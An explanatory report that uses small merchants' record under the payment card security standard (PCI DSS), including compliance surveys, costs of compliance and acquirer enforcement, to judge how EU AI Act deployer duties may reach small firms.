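# How AI safety duties reach small firms, judged by their record on payment card and cybersecurity rules

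## How a rule made elsewhere comes to bind a small firm

Laws on artificial intelligence, above all the European Union's AI Act, place duties on the companies that build AI systems and on the organisations that use them at work. Many of those users are small firms, such as recruitment agencies, letting agents and dental practices, with no lawyer or compliance officer on staff. It is hard to say yet how many of them will comply, because the laws are new.

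Payment card security rules offer some evidence of how a rule made elsewhere comes to bind a small firm. For about two decades, every business that accepts payment cards, even a market stall, has had to follow a detailed security standard written by the card industry. The card companies do not inspect most of these businesses and instead rely on banks, self-assessment forms, outside suppliers, and rules about who pays when a thief uses a card. Researchers and the industry have partly measured how small firms responded to each of these, and governments have since tried similar methods with cybersecurity rules.

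### What happens when a customer pays by card

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) describes the chain of parties behind a card sale. When a florist sells a bouquet to a customer with a Visa card, the florist is the merchant, the industry's word for any business that accepts cards. The issuer is the bank that issued the card and keeps the customer's account. The acquirer is the bank or processing company that provides the account through which the florist takes cards. Visa is the card network, which connects the acquirer to the issuer.

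The customer taps the card on the terminal, which sends the card's details and the amount to the acquirer. The acquirer passes them through Visa's network to the issuer, which approves or refuses the payment. The answer comes back along the same route within seconds. Later the issuer pays, and the acquirer sees that the funds reach the florist's account. For this service, the florist pays a fee, which Visa calls the "merchant discount" in *The power of the network*, its introduction to card acceptance.

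Payment equipment varies in ways that matter a good deal for security. An online shop usually reaches its acquirer through a payment gateway such as Stripe or Square. In a physical shop, a terminal that belongs to the acquirer sends the card details straight to the bank, while a till system that the merchant owns may keep a copy, which is what thieves target.

Some small merchants have no direct contract with an acquirer. They sign up instead with a payment facilitator, a company that takes on sellers and handles their card payments. Their obligations are not much lighter, because Visa applies its requirements to these merchants as if they had contracted with an acquirer directly.

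### A private standard with contracts behind it

The five big card brands, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB, once ran separate security programmes with roughly similar aims, according to iiab.live's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. A merchant who took several cards therefore faced several sets of rules. In 2004 the brands agreed on a single text, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it.

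Visa's *Data security compliance* lists the standard's twelve requirements in six groups. A merchant must protect its network and change the passwords that came with its equipment. It must guard any card data it stores and encrypt the data when sending it over public networks. It must also protect its systems against malware and keep its software secure. Three requirements limit access to card data to staff who need it, each with their own login, and call for locked doors where necessary. The merchant must also log who accesses the data, test its defences, and maintain a written security policy. Rahaman and colleagues counted 79 detailed items under these requirements in the version then in force.

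A florist with one bank-owned card terminal has little to do under most of the payment card standard's requirements, but a florist who runs till software on the same office computer as the shop's email has a lot to do. The PCI Security Standards Council says small merchants often have simpler systems and less card data, which can reduce the work. The standard still covers every merchant, regardless of its size or how few cards it takes.

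The Council writes the rules, but each card network enforces them for its own cards through contracts. According to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, its rules govern its client banks and, "by extension", the merchants those banks serve. If a merchant breaks the standard or fails to fix a security problem, Visa may charge the merchant's bank, known as the acquirer, a penalty called a non-compliance assessment. The acquirer must pay it and may not present it as a penalty that Visa imposed on the merchant. After a breach, Visa may waive the penalty if a forensic investigation finds no sign that the merchant was out of compliance before or during the breach.

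The acquirer then deals with the florist under its own agreement. According to Rahaman and colleagues, a merchant has to send its compliance report to the acquirer to keep its account active. A florist who refuses can in principle lose the account, and with it the ability to take cards. The arrangement doesn't need a statute or a public inspector, but it does need a bank that is willing to press its own paying customers to comply.

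### Four levels of merchant

The networks ask for more proof of compliance from large merchants than from small ones, and they measure size by annual card transactions. Secondary accounts of the merchant levels often disagree, so the networks' own schedules are more reliable. The thresholds below are Visa's, as reproduced by AT Integrated (2016), a Maryland company. The filing duties come from Visa's list for merchants and from Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*.

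| Level | Visa transactions a year | Yearly filing under Visa's schedule | Yearly filing under Mastercard's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | Report on compliance from an outside assessor, or from internal staff if a company officer signs it, plus a signed attestation | Report on compliance |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire and attestation | Self-assessment questionnaire, with an approved assessor's involvement for some versions of the form |
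| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire and attestation | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| 4 | Under 20,000 online, or up to 1 million in all | Self-assessment questionnaire, or another exercise that the acquirer chooses | Self-assessment questionnaire, though Mastercard does not require proof of compliance |

A merchant declares its own compliance on a self-assessment questionnaire (SAQ). Visa's Australian schedule adds a quarterly scan of internet-facing systems by an approved scanning vendor at Levels 1 to 3, and at Level 4 "if applicable".

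Level 4 covers a wider range of merchants than "smallest" suggests. A supermarket that takes 2,700 Visa payments a day at its tills still falls just inside it. An independently owned franchise of a famous sandwich chain can also qualify, because Visa generally leaves its sales out of the parent company's count. Rahaman and colleagues cite an estimate that 85% of merchants worldwide sell less than $1 million a year online, which gives a rough idea of how many are in Level 4. Visa may move a merchant to a stricter level after a breach, even if its sales have not grown.

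The tables disagree about how often a small firm must file and which level it belongs to. In a summary they call tentative, Rahaman and colleagues say that merchants at every level file the questionnaire quarterly and that Level 4 simply means fewer than 20,000 transactions. On that reading the florist files four times a year, and a shop with 50,000 sales over the counter belongs to Level 3. Under the networks' schedules the florist files once a year at most, and the shop is Level 4. Visa's own Australian page adds to the confusion by putting the Level 4 questionnaire under a quarterly heading.

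### Complying is one duty and proving it is another

Filing the form is called validation, and it is meant to show the acquirer that the firm complies. Visa describes validation as "separate and distinct" from the duty to comply. A florist could follow the rules but never return the form, or return it with every answer ticked "yes" without following them.

For years Visa asked small merchants to comply but did not require their banks, known as acquirers, to collect proof. In October 2015, Visa's bulletin *Acquirers Must Ensure Small Merchants Meet New Data Security Program Compliance Requirements* (2015) required acquirers in the United States and Canada to have their Level 4 merchants validate compliance every year from 31 January 2017. A merchant could stop the yearly validation if it took at least 75% of its transactions through chip terminals or approved encryption and kept no sensitive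 card data after a sale, but it still had to comply.

Mastercard never went as far as Visa. It requires Level 4 merchants to comply, but it does not require Level 3 or Level 4 merchants to validate their compliance. It asks the acquirer to show that it has a programme for managing security risk among them. The florist may still get a questionnaire, because the acquirer has to satisfy Visa's rule and limit its own exposure.

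A "compliance" figure for small firms can mislead, because banks can count returned forms much more easily than they can check what shops do. The rate of returned forms can be high even when few shops are secure.

### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

AI laws similarly divide responsibility between those who make a system and those who use it. The EU's AI Act calls them providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. US state laws usually call this party the developer. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work.

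A recruitment agency with 12 staff might rent CV-screening software for a monthly fee. Its recruiters would upload a job description and 300 applications, the software would score each applicant, and the recruiters would read the top 30. The software company is the provider. It chose the model, decided what the scores mean and did whatever testing was done. The agency is the deployer. It decides which vacancies to run through the software, how far down the ranking to read, and whether a person looks at the other 270 applications. If the agency put its own brand on the software and sold it to other agencies, it would also take on the provider's role.

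A firm of any size can be a deployer. The agency becomes one on the day a recruiter starts using the tool, even if it has signed nothing and no one there has heard the term. The florist, by contrast, has an agreement with a bank that mentions PCI DSS. The agency also has heavier duties because the Act lists hiring among the sensitive uses that make a product a high-risk system.

### How many small firms use AI

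In the United States, roughly one small firm in five, or a little more, uses AI. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Using the release of 22 October 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages six successive surveys and reports AI use at 23.3% of firms with one to four employees, 21.1% of those with five to nine, 22.1% of those with 10 to 19, and 40.7% of those with 250 or more. The small differences among the smallest classes may be noise, as the averages come without margins of error.

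AI use seems to be growing more slowly among the smallest firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, with no significant change among smaller firms. Comparisons over a longer period are risky because the Bureau's question has changed twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", and since 19 October 2026, under an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Willison's averages are the last based entirely on the wording used between those two changes.

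Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. The share was 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) notes that Eurostat counts only businesses with at least ten employees and self-employed persons combined, so the European figures leave out the smallest firms, such as a florist with two assistants.

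Within that population, larger enterprises use AI more everywhere, though national levels differ a lot. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 17.2% of small enterprises and 57.7% of large ones used AI in 2025. Latvia's Centrālā statistikas pārvalde reported shares of 15.3% and 62.9% for 2026 in *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Finland is far ahead, with 55% of all enterprises using AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

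These surveys count the agency, which uses AI to rank people, together with a builder who asks a chatbot to tidy up a quotation. A Eurobarometer survey, which The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) covered in October, gives a closer indication. It found that 42% of small, medium and mid-sized firms used AI or "algorithmic management", which is software that helps managers organise work or make decisions about staff. Of these users, 36% monitored performance and productivity with it and 30% handled logistics, planning and staff scheduling. The 42% surely overstates the share of small firms with high-risk systems, because most users called their use limited and experimental and the measure includes systems without AI. Nobody seems to have a good count of such firms.

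### Why the two cases resemble each other

The florist and the agency are responsible for technology that they use but did not build and, for the most part, cannot examine, such as the florist's till software and the agency's screening model. In the card system, this caused breaches. Visa's 2015 bulletin reported that forensic investigators had linked break-ins at merchants to payment software that outside firms had installed badly, with remote-access accounts on shared or default logins. *PCI DSS compliance*, also from Visa, describes payment applications whose vendors designed them to keep the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after the sale, which violates PCI DSS. A shopkeeper who bought one of these products was violating the standard from the first transaction, probably without knowing it.

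The agency could end up in much the same position. If the screening model marks applicants down for gaps in their work history, parents returning to work would lose interviews, while the recruiters would see a shortlist of 30 plausible people and have no reason to doubt it.

In both cases the harm falls mostly on people outside the firm. Thieves use the stolen card numbers to defraud cardholders and the banks that issued the cards, and the rejected applicants miss out on a job. A small firm that bears little of the harm has a weak reason to spend an afternoon on prevention, and any mandate of this kind has to overcome that problem.

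The comparison has at least two limits, which later sections test. Card fraud shows up on someone's statement, but an applicant rejected by software seldom learns why. The florist also depends on an acquirer that can close its account, while the recruitment agency answers to the law directly, without a bank in between.

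## How many small merchants comply, and why the others do not

Probably fewer than half of the small merchants in the United States have shown their acquirers that they comply with PCI DSS. The best single estimate, from 2014, is 39%. Nobody seems to have inspected a random sample of small shops to check what card data their tills store, so the figures for these shops come from forms they returned or from what their owners said. Outside assessors have collected better data, but on larger organisations.

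### What Visa published

For years Visa was the only card network that published compliance rates for US merchants. According to Digital Transactions' *New Study Says More Than 30% of Big Merchants Are Not PCI-Compliant*, Visa reported for June 2014 that 97% of about 450 Level 1 merchants and 88% of about 972 Level 2 merchants had validated their compliance. Visa gave no percentage for Level 4, the smallest merchants, and usually described their compliance as "moderate". There were more than 5 million Level 4 merchants, and they accounted for nearly a third of Visa's transactions.

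Visa had little evidence for its description of Level 4 compliance. A Visa spokesperson said in American Banker's *No Dramatic Change In Merchant PCI Compliance* that the company judged Level 4 from what acquirers told it, and for years Visa did not require acquirers to collect proof from merchants that small. Mastercard has even less information. Under its *Your role in engaging merchants*, acquirers file a quarterly status form on Levels 1 to 3 and can choose whether to track Level 4.

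### The acquirers' own count

In September and October 2014 the Merchant Acquirers' Committee, a US trade association with more than 500 members, surveyed acquirers about their merchants' compliance. Branden Williams, a security consultant who used to audit merchants against PCI DSS, oversaw the study. Its main purpose was to learn what breaches cost merchants and acquirers, so the compliance rates were something of a by-product (Williams 2015, *The effects of breaches*). Twenty-five acquirers gave usable answers. Together they had 1.14 million merchants, about 15% of the US total.

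| Merchant level | Compliant, according to Visa | Compliant, according to the 25 acquirers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 69% |
| 3 | 61% | 67% |
| 4 | "moderate" | 39% |

Williams told Digital Transactions that much of the difference came from acquirers reporting merchants to Visa as compliant when they might not be. A network can fine an acquirer for a non-compliant merchant, which gives the acquirer a reason to overstate compliance. Some over-reporting was a matter of judgement, since a merchant might miss a few of the standard's 200-plus detailed rules and still run a secure business, and an acquirer who knew this might mark it as compliant. Timing also explained a little of the difference, because merchants have their annual audits at different points in the year.

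The exact numbers are uncertain. Fifteen per cent of the country's Level 1 merchants would be fewer than 70 firms, and at Level 3 the acquirers' figure was higher than Visa's. Still, timing is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap at Level 1. Visa got its figures from companies it could fine, while Williams surveyed the same kind of companies without the threat of a fine. Any authority that enforces a rule through middlemen's reports, and punishes them for reporting low compliance, should expect some of the same inflation.

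Even the 39% may be too high. A hundred acquirers and resellers replied, but Williams discarded 75 incomplete replies. Many of the questions were technical, and the person answering may not have had the expertise. The acquirers that could say how many of their small merchants complied were probably the ones with a working programme.

### What small merchants said about themselves

ControlScan, which sells compliance services to small merchants and their acquirers, began a yearly survey of Level 4 merchants in 2009. It ran the first survey with the National Retail Federation and a research group called the PCI Knowledge Base, and later ones with Merchant Warehouse, a Boston firm that signs up merchants for card processing.

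| Survey | Replies | Aware of PCI DSS | Validated, among the aware | Validated, among all replies | Rate their risk of a breach as low or nil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 220 | 83% | about 75% | 62% | 72% |
| 2010 | 628 | 47% | 47% | about 22% | about 85% |
| 2011 | 621 | 53% | 57% | about 30% | 83% |
| 2012 | over 600 | 54% | 50% | about 27% | 79% |

The 2009 figures come from SC Magazine's *Small businesses largely not PCI compliant*. Those for 2010 and 2011 come from Digital Transactions' *Awareness of PCI Remains "Shockingly Low" Among Small Merchants, Study Finds* and its coverage a year earlier. Those for 2012 come from American Banker's *Small Merchants Still Don't 'Get' Card Data Security*. The shares of all replies for 2010 to 2012 are the share of owners who had heard of the standard multiplied by the share of those who had validated against it. This assumes that owners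 who had never heard of the standard had not validated. The 75% for 2009 comes from reversing this calculation.

Awareness cannot really have fallen from 83% to 47% in a year. The figure changed because different kinds of merchants answered. SC Magazine described the 2009 respondents as merchants with no more than 20,000 online Visa transactions a year, and Heather Foster of ControlScan told American Banker that online merchants know the standard better than shops do. In 2012, at least, invitations went by email to companies in the databases of the two sponsors, a security firm and a card processor. These databases held customers and firms that had made enquiries. Foster said the researchers tried to keep this from skewing the results, but it is hard to see how they could have fully succeeded, and the survey probably overstates awareness. Even so, 46% of the 2012 respondents did not know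 the standard.

Digital Transactions reported in 2013 that, in the next year's survey, 69% of small merchants were somewhat or very familiar with the standard and 70% had validated, up from 50%. If the 70% is again a share of those who knew the standard, about 48% of all respondents had validated. Internet News' *Is PCI-DSS Compliance Lacking among Small Businesses?* (2014) covers a separate survey for the security vendor Fortinet in December 2013. In that survey, 22% of small retailers admitted that they did not comply and 14% were unsure, so at most 64% thought they did.

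Excluding the unusual 2009 sample, estimates of compliance for 2010 to 2014 range from about a fifth to about two-thirds of small merchants. The higher estimates rely on owners' own reports that they comply. The acquirers' estimate of 39% is near the middle and is the only one based on records for more than a few hundred merchants.

### Verizon's figures for larger organisations

Writers on PCI DSS most often quote a far lower figure, for a different population. Verizon's consulting arm collects reports from assessors at six companies, itself included. The assessors visit an organisation a few months before its annual audit and check every applicable item in the standard. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) defines "full compliance" as the share of organisations that have every item in place on that interim visit.

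The share of organisations in Verizon's samples that complied was 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019, 43.4% in 2020, 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. Verizon partly blames the last fall on the work of moving to version 4.0 of the standard. The samples had also become small. Verizon's totals for requirements checked imply about 35 reports in 2022 and about 65 in 2023, so the 14.3% represents about nine organisations.

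One missing control is enough to fail, though organisations in the 2023 sample lacked only 4.5% of the required controls on average. Organisations most often failed on vulnerability scans, followed by the inventory of systems that the standard covers. Few small merchants ever see an assessor, so the series provides almost no evidence about them. It shows how quickly compliance lapses, since nearly all the organisations in it had passed an earlier audit.

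Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, take Verizon's 32.4% as the success rate of the card standard and compare it with 92% for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and 87% for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The comparison doesn't work because nobody had measured compliance with those two laws. Park and Hastings instead divided the number of penalties by the number of organisations covered, multiplied by 10,000 and subtracted the result from one, so any firm that no regulator has looked at counts towards success. Two of Williams's 25 acquirers reported fines. If each had one fine, the same formula would put compliance among their 1.14 million merchants at about 98%, while the acquirers themselves put it at 39% for the smallest merchants.

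There is little evidence on small merchants since then. ControlScan's *Report ISOs Acquirers Finding Innovative Ways to Address Merchant PCI Compliance* (2020) describes growing difficulties with merchant compliance. Moynagh and Pierce, two executives at the security company VikingCloud, write in the slide deck *Risk-Directed Security* that version 4.0 of the standard increased the number of requirements from 370 to more than 500, all of them mandatory since March 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2014 count under the longer version, and there is no obvious reason to think that the longer version has raised the share of small merchants that comply.

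### Most of those who had not validated did not know or did not understand

Of every 100 small merchants who answered ControlScan's 2011 survey, 47 did not know of the standard, 30 knew of it and had validated, and 23 knew of it but had not validated. About 14 of those 23 (61%) gave "don't understand" as a reason. Not knowing of the standard or not understanding it therefore accounts for about 61 of the 70 who had not validated. Cost, refusal, forgetfulness and everything else account for the other nine or so.

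The breakdown relies on merchants' own answers, and "don't understand" is easier to admit than "couldn't be bothered". But it fits other things merchants said. In 2010 only half of respondents understood that compliance was mandatory. A year later, 60% of merchants who knew the standard called it mandatory, as did 82% of those with more than 50 employees, where someone was more likely to have been told.

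How merchants learn about the standard also affects whether they comply. Markiyan Malko, who ran PCI compliance at Merchant Warehouse, told Digital Transactions that some merchants first learned of it from an unexplained fee on a statement four months after signing up. When an outside company then called to discuss the fee, most did not recognise the caller and did not take the call. Malko wanted sales staff to raise the subject in the first conversation, but conceded that this "adds friction to the sales cycle".

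The language is an obstacle for merchants who do read the rules. Small merchants felt "frustrated and bewildered" by the requirements, according to ControlScan's *Research Finds PCI DSS Awareness High Among Small Merchants* (2009). Professionals have trouble too. For *Factors Influencing the Adoption of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2015), a master's dissertation at Trinity College Dublin, Noonan interviewed 13 people in the Irish and international card industry, including two auditors, an acquirer and an employee of the PCI Security Standards Council. The interviewees often called the wording vague, confusing or ambiguous. The two auditors said they turned to Visa's own documents to work out what the standard meant. The Council's employee said that translations could lose nuances and that only the English text was reliable, which is a problem for merchants who don't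 read English. Most of the interviewees found the 2015 versions clearer than earlier ones.

All eight merchants and service providers whom Noonan interviewed had to meet the Level 1 rules, so none of them was a small merchant by the networks' definition. Their experience mainly indicates the least difficulty that small merchants are likely to face. If a company with its own security staff has to ask an auditor what a sentence in the rules means, a florist without such staff is unlikely to find it easier to understand.

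### Owners who think no thief would bother

Between 72% and 85% of the merchants in ControlScan's surveys rated their risk of a breach as low or nil. Foster called this a false sense of security and said that many owners "think they're too small for anybody to care about". Her evidence was that most breaches happen at small merchants. Jones and Chan (2015) similarly reported in a Visa webinar, *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System*, that Level 4 merchants accounted for 93% of the breaches Visa handled worldwide in 2014 and 2015.

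The owners have a better case than this suggests, because small merchants have fewer known breaches than their numbers would predict. Level 4 merchants, the smallest, are about 99.9% of US merchants by Visa's counts but had 93% of the breaches. Per merchant, a larger firm was dozens of times more likely to have a known breach. This ratio is rough because the breach figures are worldwide, the merchant counts are American, and a breach at a large chain is easier to notice. Williams found no statistically significant difference in breaches among Levels 1, 3 and 4, but his sample had too few large merchants and too few breaches to detect one.

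A florist who thinks a thief is unlikely to pick this particular shop is right, but may wrongly assume that thieves have to choose shops individually. Jones and Chan describe attackers targeting large numbers of small, interconnected merchants. The breached small merchants in the US cases typically had the remote access and shared logins that Visa blamed in its 2015 bulletin, and no anti-malware software. The intrusion often began with a phishing email to the company that maintained the tills, so thieves could breach a shop they had never heard of.

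### Cost and the lack of anyone to do the work

Larger companies named cost as the main obstacle to compliance, followed by complexity, in a Ponemon Institute study summarised in ASIS's *The Rewards of PCI Compliance* (2010). Compliant companies spent an average of 35% of their IT security budgets on PCI DSS. One of Noonan's interviewees complained of paying €16,000 to €20,000 for an audit, and another organisation spent €50,000 to €60,000 a year on audits and penetration tests.

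A florist pays for none of that, because Level 4 merchants can assess themselves. But finding out which rules apply, learning the vocabulary, checking the equipment and filling in the form take about as long for a shop with 10,000 sales a year as for one with 500,000. For a merchant with 6 million transactions, the Level 1 threshold, €60,000 comes to one cent a sale. If the florist's time and fees come to $300 a year and the shop makes 10,000 card sales, compliance costs three cents a sale, for much less security work.

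A lack of staff is probably the bigger obstacle. Every organisation Noonan spoke to had dedicated IT staff for PCI DSS, and most interviewees thought a merchant without them would struggle. One said that it "must be a nightmare" for anyone below Level 1. Moynagh and Pierce cite a 2025 survey by their company, VikingCloud, in which 74% of small-business owners managed cybersecurity themselves or relied on untrained family or friends. Nearly half said that they or their helper lacked proper training or did not fully understand the risk. VikingCloud sells security services to these firms, so it has an interest in this result, but the finding is plausible.

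For *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standards (PCI DSS) Compliance in Restaurants*, Kalkan, Kwansa and Cobanoglu surveyed 1,000 trade magazine subscribers in November 2007, all in charge of technology at a restaurant company. Of the 190 who sent usable answers, only 32% had IT as their main job, and 20% were owners or operators. By their own ratings, no company fully met all twelve of the standard's requirements. About a third did not give each employee a separate login, and 18% did not use anti-virus software, which is cheap and easy to install.

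Fine-dining restaurants did worst. About 56% had a proper firewall in place, against 79% of casual restaurants and 76% of fast-food companies. Kalkan and colleagues suggest this is because most fine-dining restaurants are independent and lack the resources of a chain. That is plausible, but only 32 fine-dining restaurants answered, and the study did not compare independents with chains directly. Many of the respondents were chains, some with revenue above $1 billion, so the results for the whole sample are almost certainly better than a small independent restaurant's.

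This evidence suggests that the hours compliance takes from the owner deter small firms more than the expense does, though money matters too, and that sending someone to do the work would help them more than a subsidy.

### Lapsing after a first success

Some merchants comply once and stop. Near the end of 2016, the Merchant Acquirers' Committee and ControlScan surveyed 115 acquirers, resellers and payment facilitators about their Level 4 merchants. Digital Transactions' *Survey Results Show a Surprising Slowdown in Merchant Compliance* reports that 62% said their merchants' compliance rate had risen, down from three-quarters the year before, while 38% said it had stayed flat or fallen. About two-thirds of those who reported a worse rate said the reason was that merchants who had once validated were not doing it again.

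The acquirers named two reasons. Some merchants did not know that they had to revalidate every year, and others "don't want to go through the process again". Respondents also thought that the questionnaires were getting harder for small firms to follow. These are the acquirers' opinions, and the merchants might give different reasons. ControlScan's Chris Bucolo was surprised by how many merchants had let their validation lapse, although his company sells revalidation and would have been expected to know.

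Larger organisations lapse too, as Verizon's figures show, but they lapse between audits and restore their controls before the next one. A florist who lapses may not notice for years. The person who filled in the form may have left, or the reminder may have gone to an old email address, and the card terminal still works.

### What the florist stands to lose

The 2014 study also makes it possible to ask whether a small merchant would gain anything by complying. Among the 1.14 million merchants, 119 had a breach in the previous twelve months. That is one in about 9,600. Fines after a breach averaged $18,500. If every breach led to a fine of that size, the expected fine would be

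$18,500 ÷ 9,600 ≈ $2 a year.

Even this is too high, because only two of the acquirers reported any fine.

Suppose that compliance costs the florist $300 a year, counting fees and a few hours of the owner's time. It pays for itself if the cost is smaller than the chance of a breach, times the share of that chance that compliance removes, times the loss. If compliance removed the whole risk, the loss would have to be $300 × 9,600, or about $2.9 million, before the florist broke even. The answer depends heavily on what one assumes about the risk:

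| Assumption | Loss at which $300 a year breaks even |
|---|---|
| Known breaches only; compliance prevents all of them | $2.9 million |
| Known breaches only; compliance prevents half | $5.7 million |
| Ten times as many breaches as acquirers know of; compliance prevents all | $290,000 |
| Ten times as many breaches; compliance prevents half | $570,000 |

The tenfold figure is a guess, but the estimate should include some allowance for undetected breaches. Acquirers count only the breaches that somebody traced to a shop, and the theft of a few hundred card numbers from a florist may never be discovered. Undetected breaches add to the harm, but they give the florist little extra reason to prevent them because they bring no fine or bill.

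The loss from a breach is larger than the fine. A merchant may also have to pay for forensic investigators, replacement cards and new equipment. Kalkan and colleagues describe a hack that cost an Atlanta Bread Company restaurant in Kansas City more than $25,000. The restaurant found $16,000 gone from its bank account without notice, could not buy stock for a while, and then spent $7,000 on a new till system. But the chance of a breach would have to be one in 83 for a $25,000 loss to justify spending $300 a year, and that is about 115 times the rate in the acquirers' study.

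The average cost of breaches in general is much higher. Smart Card Alliance's *What is the True Cost of a Data Breach to an Organization?* (2015) puts it at $5.9 million per organisation at the end of 2014, which would justify spending twice the $300. But large companies raise that average, and a florist cannot lose $5.9 million. An owner who has incorporated can lose little more than the business, so the worst cases cost a small firm less than a large one.

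The risk of losing customers might change the calculation, but the evidence on it conflicts. Noonan's executives worried more about their brand than about fines. In the 2014 study, 4% of acquirers saw transactions drop after a breach, 27% saw no change and the rest did not know. American Banker's *Consumers Forgive and Forget Breaches* reports research by the same committee in which only 2% of consumers said they had stayed away from the affected stores. Those were large, publicised breaches. In VikingCloud's 2025 survey, 36% named loss of customers as a consequence of cybersecurity incidents and 55% named downtime. Those incidents include ransomware, such as an attack on an animal hospital that faced a $10,000 demand to get its files back. The precautions that protect card data would sometimes prevent such attacks, but the florist's sum leaves out that benefit.

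The least certain term is how much compliance lowers the risk. According to Jones and Chan, none of the small US merchants whose breaches investigators examined had validated beforehand. If 39% of small merchants had validated and it made no difference, the chance that ten breached shops would all be unvalidated is under 1%. So small merchants that validate are probably breached less often. But the form itself may not make them safer, because the owners who return it may already be more careful. Most of the large merchants that suffered a breach had validated, but investigators found that their systems no longer matched what the assessor had seen.

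By almost any estimate, a florist who ignores PCI DSS is making a reasonable bet. An owner who expects to save only a few dollars a year by complying has little reason to find out what the standard is, so some of the ignorance that ControlScan measured may result from the low stakes. If so, education campaigns will not do much. Awareness rose only from 47% to 54% between 2010 and 2012, while ControlScan and Merchant Warehouse urged the industry to educate merchants. The jump to 69% in 2013 suggests that education can work, though a change in who answered the survey could also explain it.

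The costs and benefits are different for everyone else, because the florist does not pay for most of the harm from a breach. NAFCU (2015), a trade association for US credit unions, surveyed its members about breaches at merchants in 2014. The credit unions had lost an average of $226,000 each and expected to recover less than 0.5% of it.

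## What enforcement through acquirers achieved

When a breach at a merchant causes losses to credit unions and other card issuers, the card networks can make the merchant's acquirer pay for them, and the acquirer then tries to recover the money from the merchant. Acquirers are also supposed to collect proof of compliance from each merchant every year. They have had modest success at best with small merchants. Compliance rates seem to have fallen in the years after Visa told acquirers in the US and Canada to collect that proof from every small merchant, and many acquirers have lost confidence in the fees they used to get merchants to comply.

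### From Visa's rules to the florist's bank account

Visa has no contract with the florist, but the florist's contract with the acquirer incorporates Visa's rules, as Duncan explains in *Paymentech, L.L.C. versus Landry's Incorporated* (2023), a ruling for a US federal appeals court. Visa's *Small Merchant Security Program Requirements* oblige the acquirer to tell its merchants what the rules require, track whether they comply and report to Visa twice a year. Visa relies on these reports, so the over-reporting that Williams described makes its information less accurate.

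If thieves seem to have stolen card data, an investigator approved by the card industry examines the merchant's systems and reports whether the merchant was following PCI DSS. If the merchant was not, the network can charge the acquirer for the issuers' losses, such as refunds to cardholders and the cost of new cards, on top of the fine for non-compliance. Visa alone decides whether a breach qualifies for this charge and how much the acquirer owes, and the acquirer can appeal only to Visa. Visa passes the money to the issuers, less a fee for running the scheme.

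The charge for issuers' losses can be far larger than the fine. After the retailer Genesco announced in 2010 that hackers had entered its network, Visa fined Genesco's two acquirers $5,000 each for non-compliance and later charged them $13.3 million over the breach, as Digital Transactions reported. The acquirers took the money from Genesco's accounts.

Whether an acquirer can pass the card networks' charges on to a merchant depends on their contract. Landry's, a US restaurant and casino company, had a data breach in 2014 and 2015 that exposed about 180,000 cards. Visa and Mastercard charged its acquirer, JPMorgan Chase, about $20 million after appeals. Landry's had agreed to cover such charges, and a federal appeals court upheld the agreement. In 2019 another federal appeals court had ruled for the retailer Spec's, although Spec's was not complying with PCI DSS, according to Digital Transactions.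 The contract limited each side's liability for "consequential damages", meaning indirect losses, and the court put the networks' charges in that category. The court also held that the processor had breached the contract by keeping the merchant's money to reimburse itself, according to the law firm Orrick (2019).

The Spec's ruling probably does little for a florist, who signs the acquirer's standard form, because an acquirer that dislikes the ruling can reword the form. An acquirer that can bill the merchant for a breach also has less reason to prevent one. In theory the florist then has more reason to prevent it, but only if the florist knows about the clause that allows the billing.

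### The dispute over Cisero's

Cisero's, a family-owned Italian restaurant in Park City, Utah, learned about its clause after Visa told its bank, U.S. Bank, in March 2008 that card data had leaked from the restaurant. Visa and Mastercard had identified Cisero's as the common place where people had used their cards before thieves counterfeited them. Visa put the fraud at $1.26 million, according to The Green Sheet's *Elavon versus Cisero's dispute could have major repercussions* (2012), the fullest account in the trade press.

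The networks fined the bank. Its processing subsidiary, Elavon, took $10,000 from the restaurant's account, and the owners closed the account. In May 2010 Elavon sued for $82,692. The owners told the Utah broadcaster KSL that the withdrawals had begun without notice.

Cisero's countersued in August 2011. It had paid for two forensic examinations, and neither found proof of a break-in. The examiners did find unencrypted card numbers on the till's hard drive, the violation Visa and Mastercard alleged, according to American Banker's *Merchant Sues Processor and Bank After Alleged Breach*. So the restaurant may well have broken the rules without losing any data. Cisero's also counted only 8,107 different Visa accounts on the till and said Visa's rules allowed issuers to recover their losses only when a breach exposed at least 10,000.

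Cisero's also complained about its bank. The restaurant said that it had signed its contract before PCI DSS existed, that nobody had told it to comply, and that it never had a chance to contest the fines. It said Elavon and U.S. Bank could have challenged the fines but accepted them and passed the cost on to the restaurant. Visa replied that its charges were not meant to punish and that it took a merchant's size into account.

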